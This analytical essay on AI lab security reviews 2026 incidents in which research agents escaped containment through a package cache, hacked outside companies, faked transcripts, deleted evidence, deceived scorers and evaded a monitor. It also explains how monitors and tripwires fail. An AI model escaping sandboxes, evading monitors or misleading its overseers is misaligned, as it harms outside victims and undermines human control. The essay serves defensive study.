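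Blocking all of an agent's outbound traffic is the only setting that doesn't depend on other systems being secure. Allowing a short list of approved destinations is much better than open access, but it contains the agent only if none of those destinations can forward its traffic. OpenAI's network controls allowed traffic to the package cache, which could forward it to the internet.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic changed

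On July 20, the day after the agents took over its research cluster, OpenAI at first blocked all outbound access from the research workloads and required each to run in its own small virtual machine. It later removed the package cache from that environment and began a wider redesign, which it described in August.

The redesign has two layers of network control, one around each agent's virtual machine and another around the whole cluster. Workloads can no longer change their network boundaries or create new paths out, which is meant to prevent a repeat of the public entry points of July 19. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the shared services that agents can still reach. If the two layers are as independent as OpenAI intends, an agent would need to defeat both, whereas in July a single flaw in the cache was enough.

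The August plan's web page service looks less secure than the rest of the plan. High-risk workloads are not allowed direct or indirect internet access, but some can use this service to get stored copies of web pages. OpenAI may allow other workloads to fetch live pages through the same service. It would then be connected to both high-risk agents and the internet, which is the arrangement that failed before. OpenAI puts additional controls around the service, but two separate services would be safer.

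OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on October 23, goes further and describes an offline environment for its agents. OpenAI also had its strongest models attack the new boundaries, and they found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. OpenAI deserves credit for looking for these flaws and disclosing that it found some. But the results also suggest that more flaws remain, since the next model will probably be better at finding them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that by November OpenAI had accepted that isolated environments alone could not contain highly capable models, and was also relying on monitoring.

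Anthropic had made most of its network changes before July. It had blocked outbound traffic by default and retired some shared internal services and old configurations. After the incidents, it moved its high-risk internal hacking tests to stronger isolation and had unreleased models try to escape from it. A review of recent internal tests found no model that had broken through the boundary of its test environment. It did find several misconfigurations that models had used, but none had led to a compromise of outside systems. These were setup mistakes, like the open internet connection at Anthropic's partner, and stronger virtual machines don't correct them.

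Outside experts interviewed soon after the incident for *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reached a similar conclusion. They thought that the models best at hacking may need a completely closed test environment, because ordinary network restrictions had failed. Closing a test environment is also a much smaller job than air-gapping all of a lab's research.

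### Whether strict separation slows research too much

Strict separation could cripple the work it protects. *Implications of the AI security gap* has the most concrete account of how this could happen. Researchers would have to wait for approval to run an experiment or install a tool, and they might not be able to export large results in case the data revealed too much about the weights. They would have fewer colleagues to discuss ideas with and see less of other teams' work. Safety research could suffer more than other research because much of it consists of testing the most capable model available in many ways, which requires broad access to it.

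A lab under pressure may also give up separation it already has. Redwood Research's *How much novel security-critical infrastructure do you need during the singularity?* points out that isolating workers from one another generally makes them less efficient. AI agents might get more done if they all worked on one server, perhaps even under one account, but it would then be much harder for the lab to track what passes between them.

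The events of 2026 provide some evidence of how much these measures slow development. OpenAI slowed its model development while it rebuilt its research systems, according to Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026). Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, paused most new product features and later paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. These were large disruptions, but they came from changing a system in a hurry, so they provide little evidence of how much slower research is once the new system is running. Within a few months, most of Anthropic's teams had met the conditions for returning to their usual work.

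The essay's author thinks the drawback raised in the objection is worth accepting for a technology that could cause extreme harm. That argument is persuasive for the most dangerous models, but it doesn't justify the same rules for every experiment.

A lab can also do much of the work in advance. *Things I'd suggest to an AI lab CISO* gives the example of laying extra network cables in a building long before anyone uses them. Thiergart and colleagues want labs to be ready by 2028 or 2029 to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, so their draft concentrates on things that take years, such as buildings and chips.

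Researchers often don't need the access that strict separation takes away. Someone testing how a model responds to questions can send them through a restricted interface without reading the model's files. Interpretability research, which studies a model's internal calculations, is harder to accommodate because it needs large amounts of data from inside the model. It has to take place inside the enclave, where researchers couldn't try out code interactively. If approving an hour-long experiment takes a day, a researcher who would have run several in a day can run only one. No interface entirely solves this, so a lab would need reviewers who can approve such code within an hour.

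The objection is therefore strong against applying SL5 to all of a lab's research, but weak against the earlier measures. Removing idle connections, issuing separate credentials and isolating hacking tests take up little of researchers' time, and together they would probably have blocked the route OpenAI's agents took in July. Labs have little reason to put off these easier measures just because an air gap would be too slow.

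## Detecting an intrusion and stopping it

OpenAI's own models found ways through the boundaries it built after July, so a lab can't rely on separation alone. It also has to detect intruders who get through and give someone the authority to act before the damage spreads.

### Signs on systems that rarely change

Peripheral systems do the same few things every day, which helps defenders. A package cache hands out software, and a badge reader records who opened a door. Staff who know a system's routine can spot an intruder without knowing which flaw the intruder used. OpenAI's timeline of the July incident contains most of the signs worth watching for.

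| Sign | Where it appeared in 2026 | Common harmless cause | First thing to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new administrator account | OpenAI's package cache, June 26 | A software upgrade or a new colleague | Whether anyone requested it |
| Unusual use of a machine credential | OpenAI's package cache, July 19 | A new software release | Whether that program has ever done this before |
| Scans between internal machines | OpenAI's research network, June 27 | An inventory tool or an authorised hacking test | Whether the targets are on the permitted list |
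| Unexplained load | OpenAI's package cache, July 4 | A large training run | Which accounts are causing it |
| Files that nobody published | OpenAI's package cache, April 20 | An engineer's upload | Who owns the file |
| A new device on the private network | Hugging Face, July 12 | An employee's new laptop | Whether the owner recognises it |

Misuse of a machine credential is easier to spot than misuse of an employee's because programs behave more predictably than people. An employee might log in from a hotel at midnight, but a package cache rarely needs to start sending new kinds of requests to the service that controls everyone's access. Requests like these set off the alert on July 19.

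The earliest file that OpenAI knows an agent left in the cache dates from April 20, 18 days before the failed spreadsheet task. The agents needed the cache only to install packages, so a rule against files from any other source might have raised an alert in April.

High load is a weak sign of an intrusion because busy systems are normal at an AI lab. But it's often the only sign that the owner of a neglected system can't ignore, because it makes something stop working. OpenAI's responders found the unauthorised account in July only because the server had gone down. When a peripheral system fails for no clear reason, someone should check its accounts and recent changes before restarting it.

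### Why many systems keep no useful record

*M-Trends 2026*, the annual report of Google's incident-response company Mandiant, explains that routers and remote-access devices have little storage for logs and can't run ordinary security tools (Kutscher, 2026). So investigators often can't confirm that an intruder was there, let alone work out what else the intruder reached.

Other systems keep many logs that don't show who did what, as happened when OpenAI's agents shared a credential. Logs can also be left unread on the device itself, where anyone who takes over the device can change them. On July 19, agents deleted containers and disks they had created in OpenAI's cluster, 26 minutes before responders began to stop the agents. METR found that agents had also faked parts of some transcripts.

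A lab should copy logs off each device as the device writes them, to a store that accepts new entries but no changes to existing ones. Where a device can't keep logs, the network equipment and the login service can record its activity instead. OpenAI is setting a common minimum for monitoring logins, network traffic and cluster controls across its research environments, and is adding sensors to the underlying machines.

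### How long intruders stay unnoticed

Across more than 500,000 hours of Mandiant investigations in 2025, the median time between an intrusion and its discovery was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. Mandiant links the rise to intruders who stay for a long time, often in devices at the edge of the network that lack standard monitoring. For espionage, the median was 122 days. Victims found the first evidence themselves in 52% of cases, up from 43% in 2024, and learned of the intrusion from someone else in the rest.

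The 122-day figure is more relevant to weight theft than the 14-day figure. Copying out a terabyte at 1 megabit per second takes 93 days, so a typical spy could finish about a month before being discovered. Mandiant's figures also leave out undiscovered intrusions.

The BRICKSTORM backdoor went unnoticed for nearly 400 days in some networks. Many companies delete logs after 90 days, so when they found the backdoor, they had no record of how the intruder got in. About four hours before the alert of July 19, a 90-day limit would have erased OpenAI's record of the agents' first file in the cache too. Kutscher recommends keeping logs much longer. For a lab worried about attacks by states, two years seems like a sensible minimum.

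Even 14 days is far too slow for agents. The whole attack on Hugging Face was over in less than three days.

### Why most alerts are false

When real incidents are rare, even a good detector produces mostly false alarms. Anthropic's first search found 6 affected runs among 141,006. Suppose a detector catches 90% of affected runs and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. It would flag about 5 of the 6 affected runs, along with 1,410 harmless ones. At 15 minutes each, one person working full time would need about nine weeks to check all 1,415 alerts.

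A second check helps greatly if its mistakes are independent of the first's. The odds that a run is affected start at about 1 to 23,500. The detector is 90 times as likely to flag an affected run as a harmless one, so a flag multiplies the odds by 90, to 1 to 261. A flag from a second, equally good detector multiplies them by 90 again, to about 1 to 3.

| Checks that must both flag a run | Affected runs flagged | Harmless runs flagged | Share of alerts that are real |
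|---|---|---|---|
| One check only | 5.4 | 1,410 | 1 in 262 |
| Two independent checks | 4.9 | 14 | 1 in 4 |
| Second check repeats half of the first's false alarms | 4.9 | 705 | 1 in 146 |
| Second check repeats all of the first's answers | 5.4 | 1,410 | 1 in 262 |

With two independent checks, a person could review all 19 alerts in an afternoon, but the lab would miss slightly more affected runs because both detectors have to flag them. The third row is probably more realistic, since two detectors from the same team tend to flag the same things.

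Checks that rely on the same evidence are not independent. Anthropic reran one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, and the monitor flagged only about 1% of the agent's actions, because the agent's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. A second monitor reading the same reasoning might well have made the same mistake. It is better to pair a monitor that reads the agent's commands with a record of network traffic that the agent can't alter.

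Human reviewers can fail as a second check too. Anthropic found that its reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings about faulty training tasks as false positives, which left those tasks in use for longer. Anthropic doesn't say why, but a reviewer who has just closed 200 false alarms will expect the next one to be false.

Checking only a sample of runs keeps the number of alerts manageable, but it's nearly useless when affected runs are this rare. Before the summer, Anthropic watched some high-risk tests live but generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts afterwards. It hasn't published the sample size, but a random 10% sample would have missed all six affected runs more than half the time.

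### Decoys and tripwires

A lab can also reduce false alarms by watching for things that should never happen. For example, it can leave a decoy credential, a password or key that looks real but gives access to nothing, where an intruder is likely to look. No employee or program has any reason to use the decoy, so the lab sets an alert for any attempt to do so. A tripwire applies the same idea more widely, for example to a file that nobody should open or an address that nothing should contact.

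A detector that misses most intrusions can still be very useful if its alerts are nearly always worth reading. For example, if a lab's tripwires caught only 30% of affected runs and went off by accident in one of every 100,000 harmless runs, they would raise about three alerts across Anthropic's 141,006 runs, and two of those would probably be real.

This makes tripwires a good fit for peripheral systems. Almost nobody has a reason to browse a cooling controller, whereas people often open odd files on a busy research server. A decoy credential also needs no software on the device, because the login service raises the alert when someone tries it. Blocked connections can serve as tripwires too. Once a lab has cut its cameras off from the research network, any attempt by a camera to reach a research server is worth investigating.

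Decoys work on intruders who try the credentials they find. OpenAI's agents did this, testing the 14 Hugging Face credentials before sharing them with other agents. OpenAI is now adding what it calls "deception-based tripwires" to its research environment, along with automated tests of whether its controls work. It has published no results, so the case for decoys at AI labs is based mostly on reasoning.

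Decoys have limits. An intruder who already has a working credential may never touch one. Backup programs and security scanners can set decoys off, so the lab has to find those false alarms before it relies on the alerts. Agents that communicate could warn one another about decoys, as METR saw agents do about information they thought would spoil their scores. Somebody also has to check that each decoy opens nothing, because one that gives real access would help an intruder get in.

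### Who may stop a run

On June 27, OpenAI's staff had a correct alert and a correct explanation for it, but the run continued, so better detection wouldn't have helped. A lab has to settle in advance who may stop a run, how quickly they must decide, and what happens if they don't answer.

Under OpenAI's August plan, monitors should notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of finding something concerning. The most severe alerts, such as those for a breach of a critical security boundary, page someone at any hour, and the people paged can end the experiment. OpenAI expects the safety, security and research teams to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

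Under the rule, the pause on July 19 would have come by 13:03 UTC, even if the page had taken the full 30 minutes and the decision another 30. That is 100 minutes before the agents read the 956 secrets at 14:43, and more than four and a half hours before responders began stopping runs at 17:37.

That assumes the rule would have applied. OpenAI describes it as part of how it monitors models' reasoning, but the July 19 alert came from a separate cybersecurity tool. Staff also might not have rated the alert as severe, since it was about unusual requests. In August, OpenAI was still working out which behaviour belongs at which severity level. A lab should apply the same deadline to severe alerts from any tool, including alerts about cameras and dashboards.

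OpenAI was also still building software to end an evaluation if the people paged don't respond within a short period, though it hasn't said how short. Without this, the 30-minute rule depends on somebody responding to the page. Another planned tool would let responders halt all runs of a given type, agent or task at once. These controls have to be out of the agents' reach, since on July 19 the agents obtained credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors.

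OpenAI also plans to spell out who decides whether to isolate systems, warn outside victims or restart. Stopping a test should be much easier than restarting it. The most junior person on call should be able to stop it alone, without asking the team whose results depend on it, because a needless stop only wastes some computing time. A restart should need two people, one of them from outside that team, because a hasty restart can let the intruder back in, as OpenAI's restart on July 7 did.

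Anthropic handled this part well in July. It stopped all its hacking tests on the 23rd, the day it first saw transcripts suggesting internet access, without waiting to confirm the three incidents, which it did the next day.

### Letting software act first

Some attacks move too fast for any person on call to respond. Kutscher reports that criminals who break into a network often hand their access to another group, such as a ransomware gang. The median time between the break-in and the handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The second group still needs time to do harm, but responders can no longer count on a delay between the first alert and the handover.

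Anthropic now uses a classifier it built, a program that sorts actions into acceptable and suspicious, to monitor tests for attempts to probe or escape the environment and for unexpected internet access. Without waiting for human review, the classifier blocks a suspicious action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Ending the task keeps the model from trying again. When Anthropic replayed the Mythos 5 incident with a different filter that blocked only single actions, the model often tried something similar and had to be blocked again.

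Automatic stops also make false alarms easier to handle. The 1,410 false alarms in the earlier calculation would overwhelm a reviewer, but they are only 1% of the runs, and a lab can repeat that many. It does have to count the stopped runs separately. The model will tend to have been most persistent in those runs, so leaving them out could make it look less capable than it is. Automatic stops don't suit every system, because shutting down a cooling system on a weak alert could do more harm than the intruder.

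Automatic stops are riskier in training, where a model can learn to avoid whatever gets it stopped. Anthropic therefore modified the classifier it uses during training to avoid rewarding evasion. It also kept some high-risk training tasks paused until staff could review them.

Most of Anthropic's other changes expand its monitoring. It extended after-the-fact monitoring to nearly all internal use of agents and added sensors to its own machines. It is building controls to keep employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards. It also asks test partners to run a live monitor that is given the list of in-scope targets, and to end any run that goes beyond them.

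### Would the new monitors have caught the old incidents?

OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have paged staff more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. This is probably true, but it is weak evidence that the monitoring would catch the next incident.

OpenAI improved the monitoring with hindsight, and a detector usually does well on the case used to improve it. The agents also wrote openly about trying to deceive the scorer, which made the deception easier to detect. The Mythos 5 incident shows how a monitor can fail when an agent's reasoning sounds innocent.

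OpenAI also doesn't report a false alarm rate. A monitor that paged the team about every hacking test would also have caught the attack in time, but the team would have learned to ignore its alerts.

A page "more than a day" ahead may also have come too late for the Modal customer whose application the agents took over. The agents first extracted production credentials from Hugging Face at 04:38 UTC on July 11, and a page exactly one day before that would have come about 20 hours after the takeover. OpenAI says the monitoring would have caught the "initial relevant activity", which suggests an earlier page, but it doesn't give a time. METR can't resolve this, because OpenAI's planned fixes were outside its remit.

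Anthropic published a more informative test, because it included monitors that it hadn't built for these incidents and reported where they failed.

| Monitor | Opus 4.7 incident | Mythos 5 incident | Internal research model incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters against customers' misuse for hacking | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Filter for risky actions in Anthropic's coding tool | Blocks 55% of actions | Blocks 66% of actions | Blocks 7% of actions |
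| After-the-fact monitor | Caught | Missed | Caught, probably only because the model admitted the harm |

The first row's perfect result came from filters that the test's instructions triggered before the agent had done anything. They would have blocked a harmless hacking test just as quickly, so Anthropic turns them off for such tests. The result in the second row was only 7% because the filter was set to allow ordinary hacking exercises, and the run looked so much like one that nearly all of it got through.

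Anthropic also reports that its new real-time classifier reliably catches the behaviour in these incidents. That claim has the same weakness as OpenAI's, since Anthropic built the classifier in response to the incidents. Both companies could greatly strengthen their claims by running their monitors on incidents from other labs and publishing how many alerts the monitors raise in an ordinary week.

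## Judging whether a lab is protected

Customers, regulators and journalists have to judge a lab's security from its promises, what outsiders have found and what the lab must disclose by law, because they can't inspect its network or read its map of access paths. Most of the promises are in safety frameworks, which describe the dangers a lab watches for and how it plans to respond.

### What the frameworks promise

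Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, separates the measures Anthropic plans to carry out whatever its competitors do from those it thinks the whole industry should adopt. Of the latter, it writes, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The two sets differ widely on security. For a model that could replace the few experts able to develop new biological weapons, Anthropic recommends that the industry adopt security roughly in line with RAND's SL4, which should stop most state-backed groups. Its own plan for such a model is protection at least as strong as its existing standard, ASL-3.

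ASL-3 is meant to stop criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) puts sophisticated insiders and state attackers that use new chains of zero-days out of scope, and says that no leading developer, including Anthropic, can yet stop them.

Until May 2025, the exclusion of insiders explicitly covered only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic widened it to all sophisticated insiders about a week before it put ASL-3 into effect. It argued that few employees could steal a model, and that someone who wanted help with a weapon was more likely to get around a model's refusals than to steal its weights. This argument is reasonable if the main danger is a large number of amateurs, but it is less convincing for Mythos, which Anthropic considers capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, who can bribe or plant employees. Anthropic's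 definition of a sophisticated insider may also cover some staff at the cloud companies that host the weights.

Anthropic is clearer about its own agents. By the time its models can automate AI research, it plans to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for "concerning behavior by insiders (humans as well as AI systems themselves)". This would group agents with dishonest employees, which is roughly where they belong on RAND's scale.

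Peripheral systems get much less attention. The industry recommendations mention central control of outside applications and software updates. A non-binding plan from October 2024, still on the policy page of Anthropic (2026), went further, with an inventory of all software, scans of every incoming package, fake weights as decoys, and red-team exercises (authorised attacks by hired experts) that simulate a dishonest insider or a compromised supplier. Neither document mentions cameras or cooling.

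OpenAI's security requirements depend on what a model can do. Under version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (April 15, 2025), a model that reaches the "High" threshold can't be released until OpenAI has sufficiently reduced the risks. One that reaches "Critical" also needs safeguards during development. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from the time, called the security standard vague and pointed out that OpenAI hadn't yet specified its response to Critical models.

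That gap has since become a practical problem. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI is preparing another version of the framework, but it does not appear to have come out by early December 2026.

OpenAI's newer *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 28, 2026 explains how the company's practices fit California's law and the EU's code of practice (OpenAI, 2026). It has a section on security and lists loss of control as one of four areas of risk, next to hacking, weapons and manipulation. So OpenAI had formally recognised its own models as a source of danger about six weeks before its agents attacked Hugging Face. But its network still treated the package cache as a trusted service, and the agents used it to get out. Someone reading a framework should check whether agents appear in the section on network security as well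 as the one on dangerous models.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1 of April 17, is the only one of the three to base its standard for misuse risks directly on a RAND level. According to an independent analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the new standard, "Security Level 2+", supplements RAND's SL2 with measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. The listed attackers do not include states. SL2 covers networked devices and new vendors, but RAND first names everyday equipment at SL3, the minimum level in an example framework METR wrote for developers.

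xAI's framework of August 2025 is much less detailed. It claimed that the company's security was good enough to keep a motivated non-state attacker from stealing critical information about its models. xAI has since become part of SpaceX and may have replaced the document. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that xAI relies heavily on numerical benchmarks, but those measure what a model does. A reader has no comparable number for the network around it.

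| Framework | Security standard | How the lab's own agents appear | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Stops criminals, hacktivists and corporate spies | As insiders to monitor | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Depends on the model's abilities | As a "loss of control" risk, in the 2026 document | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group |
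| Google, April 2026 | SL2 plus measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers | As a misalignment risk, in the same category as automated AI research | Google, with limited outside accountability |

Each lab mostly checks itself. OpenAI's board has a committee that oversees the decisions of the company's leaders. Anthropic involves outsiders the most, but its yearly outside review will "focus on procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so a lab with poor security could pass by following its own procedures. Anthropic requires a fuller outside review only if a risk report is significantly redacted and also covers a model that can automate AI research. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest, can request one at other times.

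### Where the labs stand

The Financial Times reported on December 4, 2026, that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to state hackers. Two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below SL3, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully" at that level.

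Anthropic objected that RAND had done the assessments without access to Anthropic's internal systems. Reuters couldn't verify the report, and neither company immediately answered its questions. Other outlets repeated the story, including Hindustan Times in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* (2026), but they all rely on the Financial Times and add no independent evidence.

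Anthropic's objection is fair, because a reviewer who can't see inside a company will miss defences that it keeps secret. But the reviewer will also miss forgotten credentials and unmapped connections, so the company's true level of protection could be either higher or lower than the reviewer estimates.

Anthropic's own policy also makes the rating plausible. SL3 is supposed to stop insiders, but ASL-3 doesn't cover sophisticated ones, so the company could do everything it promises and still fall short of SL3. For OpenAI, the agents' takeover of a research cluster in July also supports the rating, but only indirectly, because RAND's levels rate the protection of weights and nobody has shown that the agents could reach any.

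Anthropic's August report is the most detailed public account of a lab's security. A blog post by a security practitioner, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), goes through its main points. Anthropic lists ten controls that protect its weights, including limits on outbound traffic, two-person approval, a ban on unapproved programs and network segmentation. It blacked out caveats on six of the ten without identifying which six, so readers can't tell which controls have limitations or how serious those limitations are.

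The incidents in the report are more informative than the list. In one, an employee whose use of AI wasn't logged gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents with permission checks switched off, and one of those deleted many jobs. Anthropic found out because the jobs were gone. It thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it has no monitoring record to confirm this. New controls would very likely have prevented the bypass of permission checks, though monitoring still doesn't cover all employees or all use of sensitive clusters.

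The report also says that in April, contractors at data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw in a data collection platform and obtained a key that worked for about two weeks on several models, including Mythos Preview. The dates suggest that this is the access Bloomberg described. Anthropic shut off the access within 90 minutes of learning of it and fixed the flaw the same day. Anthropic says the contractors reached no weights or customer data. The platform was a peripheral system, and none of the ten controls on weights would have drawn attention to it.

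Anthropic expects protecting model weights to get harder. It keeps adding computing capacity from providers whose security varies, and attackers' tools are improving faster than its defences. As labs check their customers more carefully and make distillation harder, stealing the weights also becomes more attractive by comparison.

Both companies are spending more on security. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that they are recruiting from US intelligence agencies. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that on November 30 Anthropic announced it would delay its next leading model by six weeks to strengthen safeguards against unauthorised hacking. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay could be longer if progress by January was unsatisfactory. A delay costs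 a company money, so it is better evidence of intent than a policy is, though it doesn't show that the work will succeed.

### What the law requires

As of early December 2026, no law in the EU, California or New York requires a lab to reach a particular RAND level. The laws mainly require labs to have adequate security, describe it and report certain incidents.

| Law | In force | Protection of weights | The lab's own agents | Deadline for reporting |
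|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | Adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure | The code treats self-exfiltration and sabotage by models as insider threats | Five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, under the code |
| California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act | January 2026 | Publish how the lab secures unreleased weights, and follow it | Publish how the lab manages risks from internal use of its models | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
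| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Broadly similar to California's | Broadly similar to California's | 72 hours |

The EU's rules are the strictest. They apply to the most capable general-purpose models, and the European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The code of practice is voluntary, but developers that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories must name the attackers they intend to stop, including insiders, and keep a register of every device and location that stores the weights. Of these laws, the Act also comes closest to covering cameras and cooling controls, because it refers to physical infrastructure.

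The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The main model in the July attack was an internal one that OpenAI never planned to release. OpenAI could therefore argue that the Act didn't cover the model, even though the attack damaged another company's live systems.

Under California's law, a large developer must follow the framework it publishes, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. This makes promises harder to ignore, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less or word their promises vaguely.

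The law defines reportable incidents narrowly. Theft of weights counts only if it results in death or injury. If a foreign intelligence service stole a lab's best model, the lab might not have to report the theft to California until someone was hurt or killed, and copies could have spread widely by then. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring can count without any injury, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises the risk of a catastrophe.

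Congress hasn't yet passed a comparable federal law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three proposals, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act contains no binding safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, which would be too late to prevent a theft or an escape during development. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for harm their models cause third parties. It is probably the most relevant to peripheral systems, because an on-site evaluator could ask to see the network.

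Members of Congress have already asked which of a company's internal systems a compromised model could reach. In a follow-up letter about the incidents at Anthropic's test partner, the Office of Rep. Casar complained that the company hadn't fully answered. This is the right question. A lab has good reason not to publish the answer, which would help an attacker, but it should be able to tell an inspector in private. If it can't, it probably hasn't mapped which systems its models can reach.

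### Whether governments should help

Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, argue that Washington should take responsibility for the labs' security instead of leaving it to the companies' business judgement. One reason is that RAND expected labs to need help from the national security community to resist the most capable states. A government may know which supplier a foreign intelligence service has compromised or which job applicant works for one. It can also lend a lab a team to test its defences by attacking as a state would. Former intelligence officers hired by labs bring experience but no longer see current intelligence.

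Labs also have too little reason to pay for security. If someone uses stolen weights to attack a hospital, the hospital and its patients suffer most of the harm. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the labs' spending on cybersecurity didn't match what they say about the risks, and that the law should require more. A company that slows down alone may fall behind less careful rivals, which is why Anthropic separated its own plans from its recommendations. A rule for all companies would remove that disadvantage, at least within one country. In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed that developers should answer to a government agency with the authority to act on their test results.

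Government help is open to several objections. The labs are rich, and taxpayers would be paying to protect private property. Governments also get hacked, as in the SolarWinds attack, and an agency's connection to a lab would give attackers another possible way in, just as a vendor's does. Any officials with access to the weights could also leak them.

A government that guards the most capable models may come to control who can use them, and it could classify the details so that outsiders can't judge whether the protection works. Strict vetting could also shut out many of the foreign researchers labs depend on.

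These objections are much stronger against government control than against narrow help, such as warnings about attackers, vetting for the few people who can read the weights, and test attacks, none of which requires officials to have the weights. Government help also matters mainly for SL4 and SL5, and the leading labs have apparently not finished SL3. Most of their remaining work at that level is ordinary engineering that they can do and pay for themselves, such as removing a dashboard's login to a build server. The law could sensibly require SL3, with the government helping labs reach SL4 and SL5. Stronger security costs companies a lot, as ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026) points out, but a legal requirement would impose that cost on all of them.

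### Evidence from weak to strong

Someone who has to judge a lab can ask which of the following it has produced.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| A policy | Which attackers the lab intends to stop, and which it has given up on | That any defence exists |
| A list of controls | Which defences the lab has chosen | Whether they work or cover every route |
| An outside audit | That the listed controls exist and staff follow them | Routes through systems outside the audit's scope |
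| A red-team exercise from a peripheral system | Whether skilled attackers can get from that system to the weights or the internet | That no other starting point would work |

The most useful part of a lab's security policy is its exclusions, which say which attackers the lab can't stop. A lab gains little by admitting this, so the admission is probably true. It also helps to check the policy's date and compare the text with the previous version, because a lab can meet its standard by lowering it, and a change to a footnote is easy to miss.

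It helps to ask what each control on a lab's list covers. "Network segmentation" could mean that nothing outside a small zone can reach the weights, or only that the office printers have their own network. A lab that says "we monitor our agents" should also say what percentage of their traffic it monitors, because the statement can be true even when coverage is very low. Anthropic's August report is unusually good here because it gives these percentages, which range from 100% for some agents down to 0.02%. For the type of traffic in which that summer's hacking incidents occurred, the rate was 0.2%.

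The retailer Target passed an audit against the card industry's security standard in September 2013, about two months before intruders put malware on its tills. How much an audit shows depends on who sets its scope. An auditor asked to examine only "the systems that store weights" may never look at the dashboard that can log in to them. An audit is better evidence if the auditor chose which systems to examine, saw the map of access paths, and could publish an unfavourable conclusion.

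Outside reviewers can sometimes reach a judgment. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined part of the February 2026 report with access to non-public material and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. That review wasn't about security, but a similar review of the ten controls, with unredacted access, would be more useful than the list of controls.

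A red-team exercise tests defences that other assessments only describe. Many exercises begin on the public internet, which mainly tests the lab's outer defences. If the team fails to get in, the lab learns nothing about what would happen after a contractor lost a password. The lab should therefore start the team with access to something peripheral, such as a camera's network socket, a vendor's account or the machine where an agent runs. The team succeeds if it reads a harmless decoy file stored with the weights or contacts a server on the internet.

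The more systems the team starts from, the less likely it is to miss every path to the weights. Suppose a lab has 200 peripheral systems, 20 of which have a usable path to the weights, and the team always finds a path from a system that has one. If it starts from ten systems picked at random, it will miss all 20 about 34% of the time. With 30 starting points, the chance falls to about 3%. A real team will overlook some paths, so a clean result is weaker evidence than these figures suggest. The lab also mustn't pick the starting points itself, because it would pick systems it remembers, and the test is meant to cover the neglected ones.

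To test whether an agent could get out, a lab can use a model as the attacker. Anthropic now asks its test partners, before they test a model, to have it look for weaknesses in its own environment and then try to escape, under close supervision and without internet access. This tests the environment better than a human team can, because the same model will be in it for hundreds or thousands of runs. But a model may try less hard when it knows people are watching, so a failed escape is weaker evidence than a successful one.

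Few labs publish exercises of this kind. In the nearest public example, which is narrower, a METR employee spent three weeks in February and March 2026 attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its agents and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed. A lab could publish a similar summary for its peripheral systems without helping attackers. It would give the number and kinds of starting points, how long the team had, how many times it reached its target, and whether a second team failed to reach it after the repairs.
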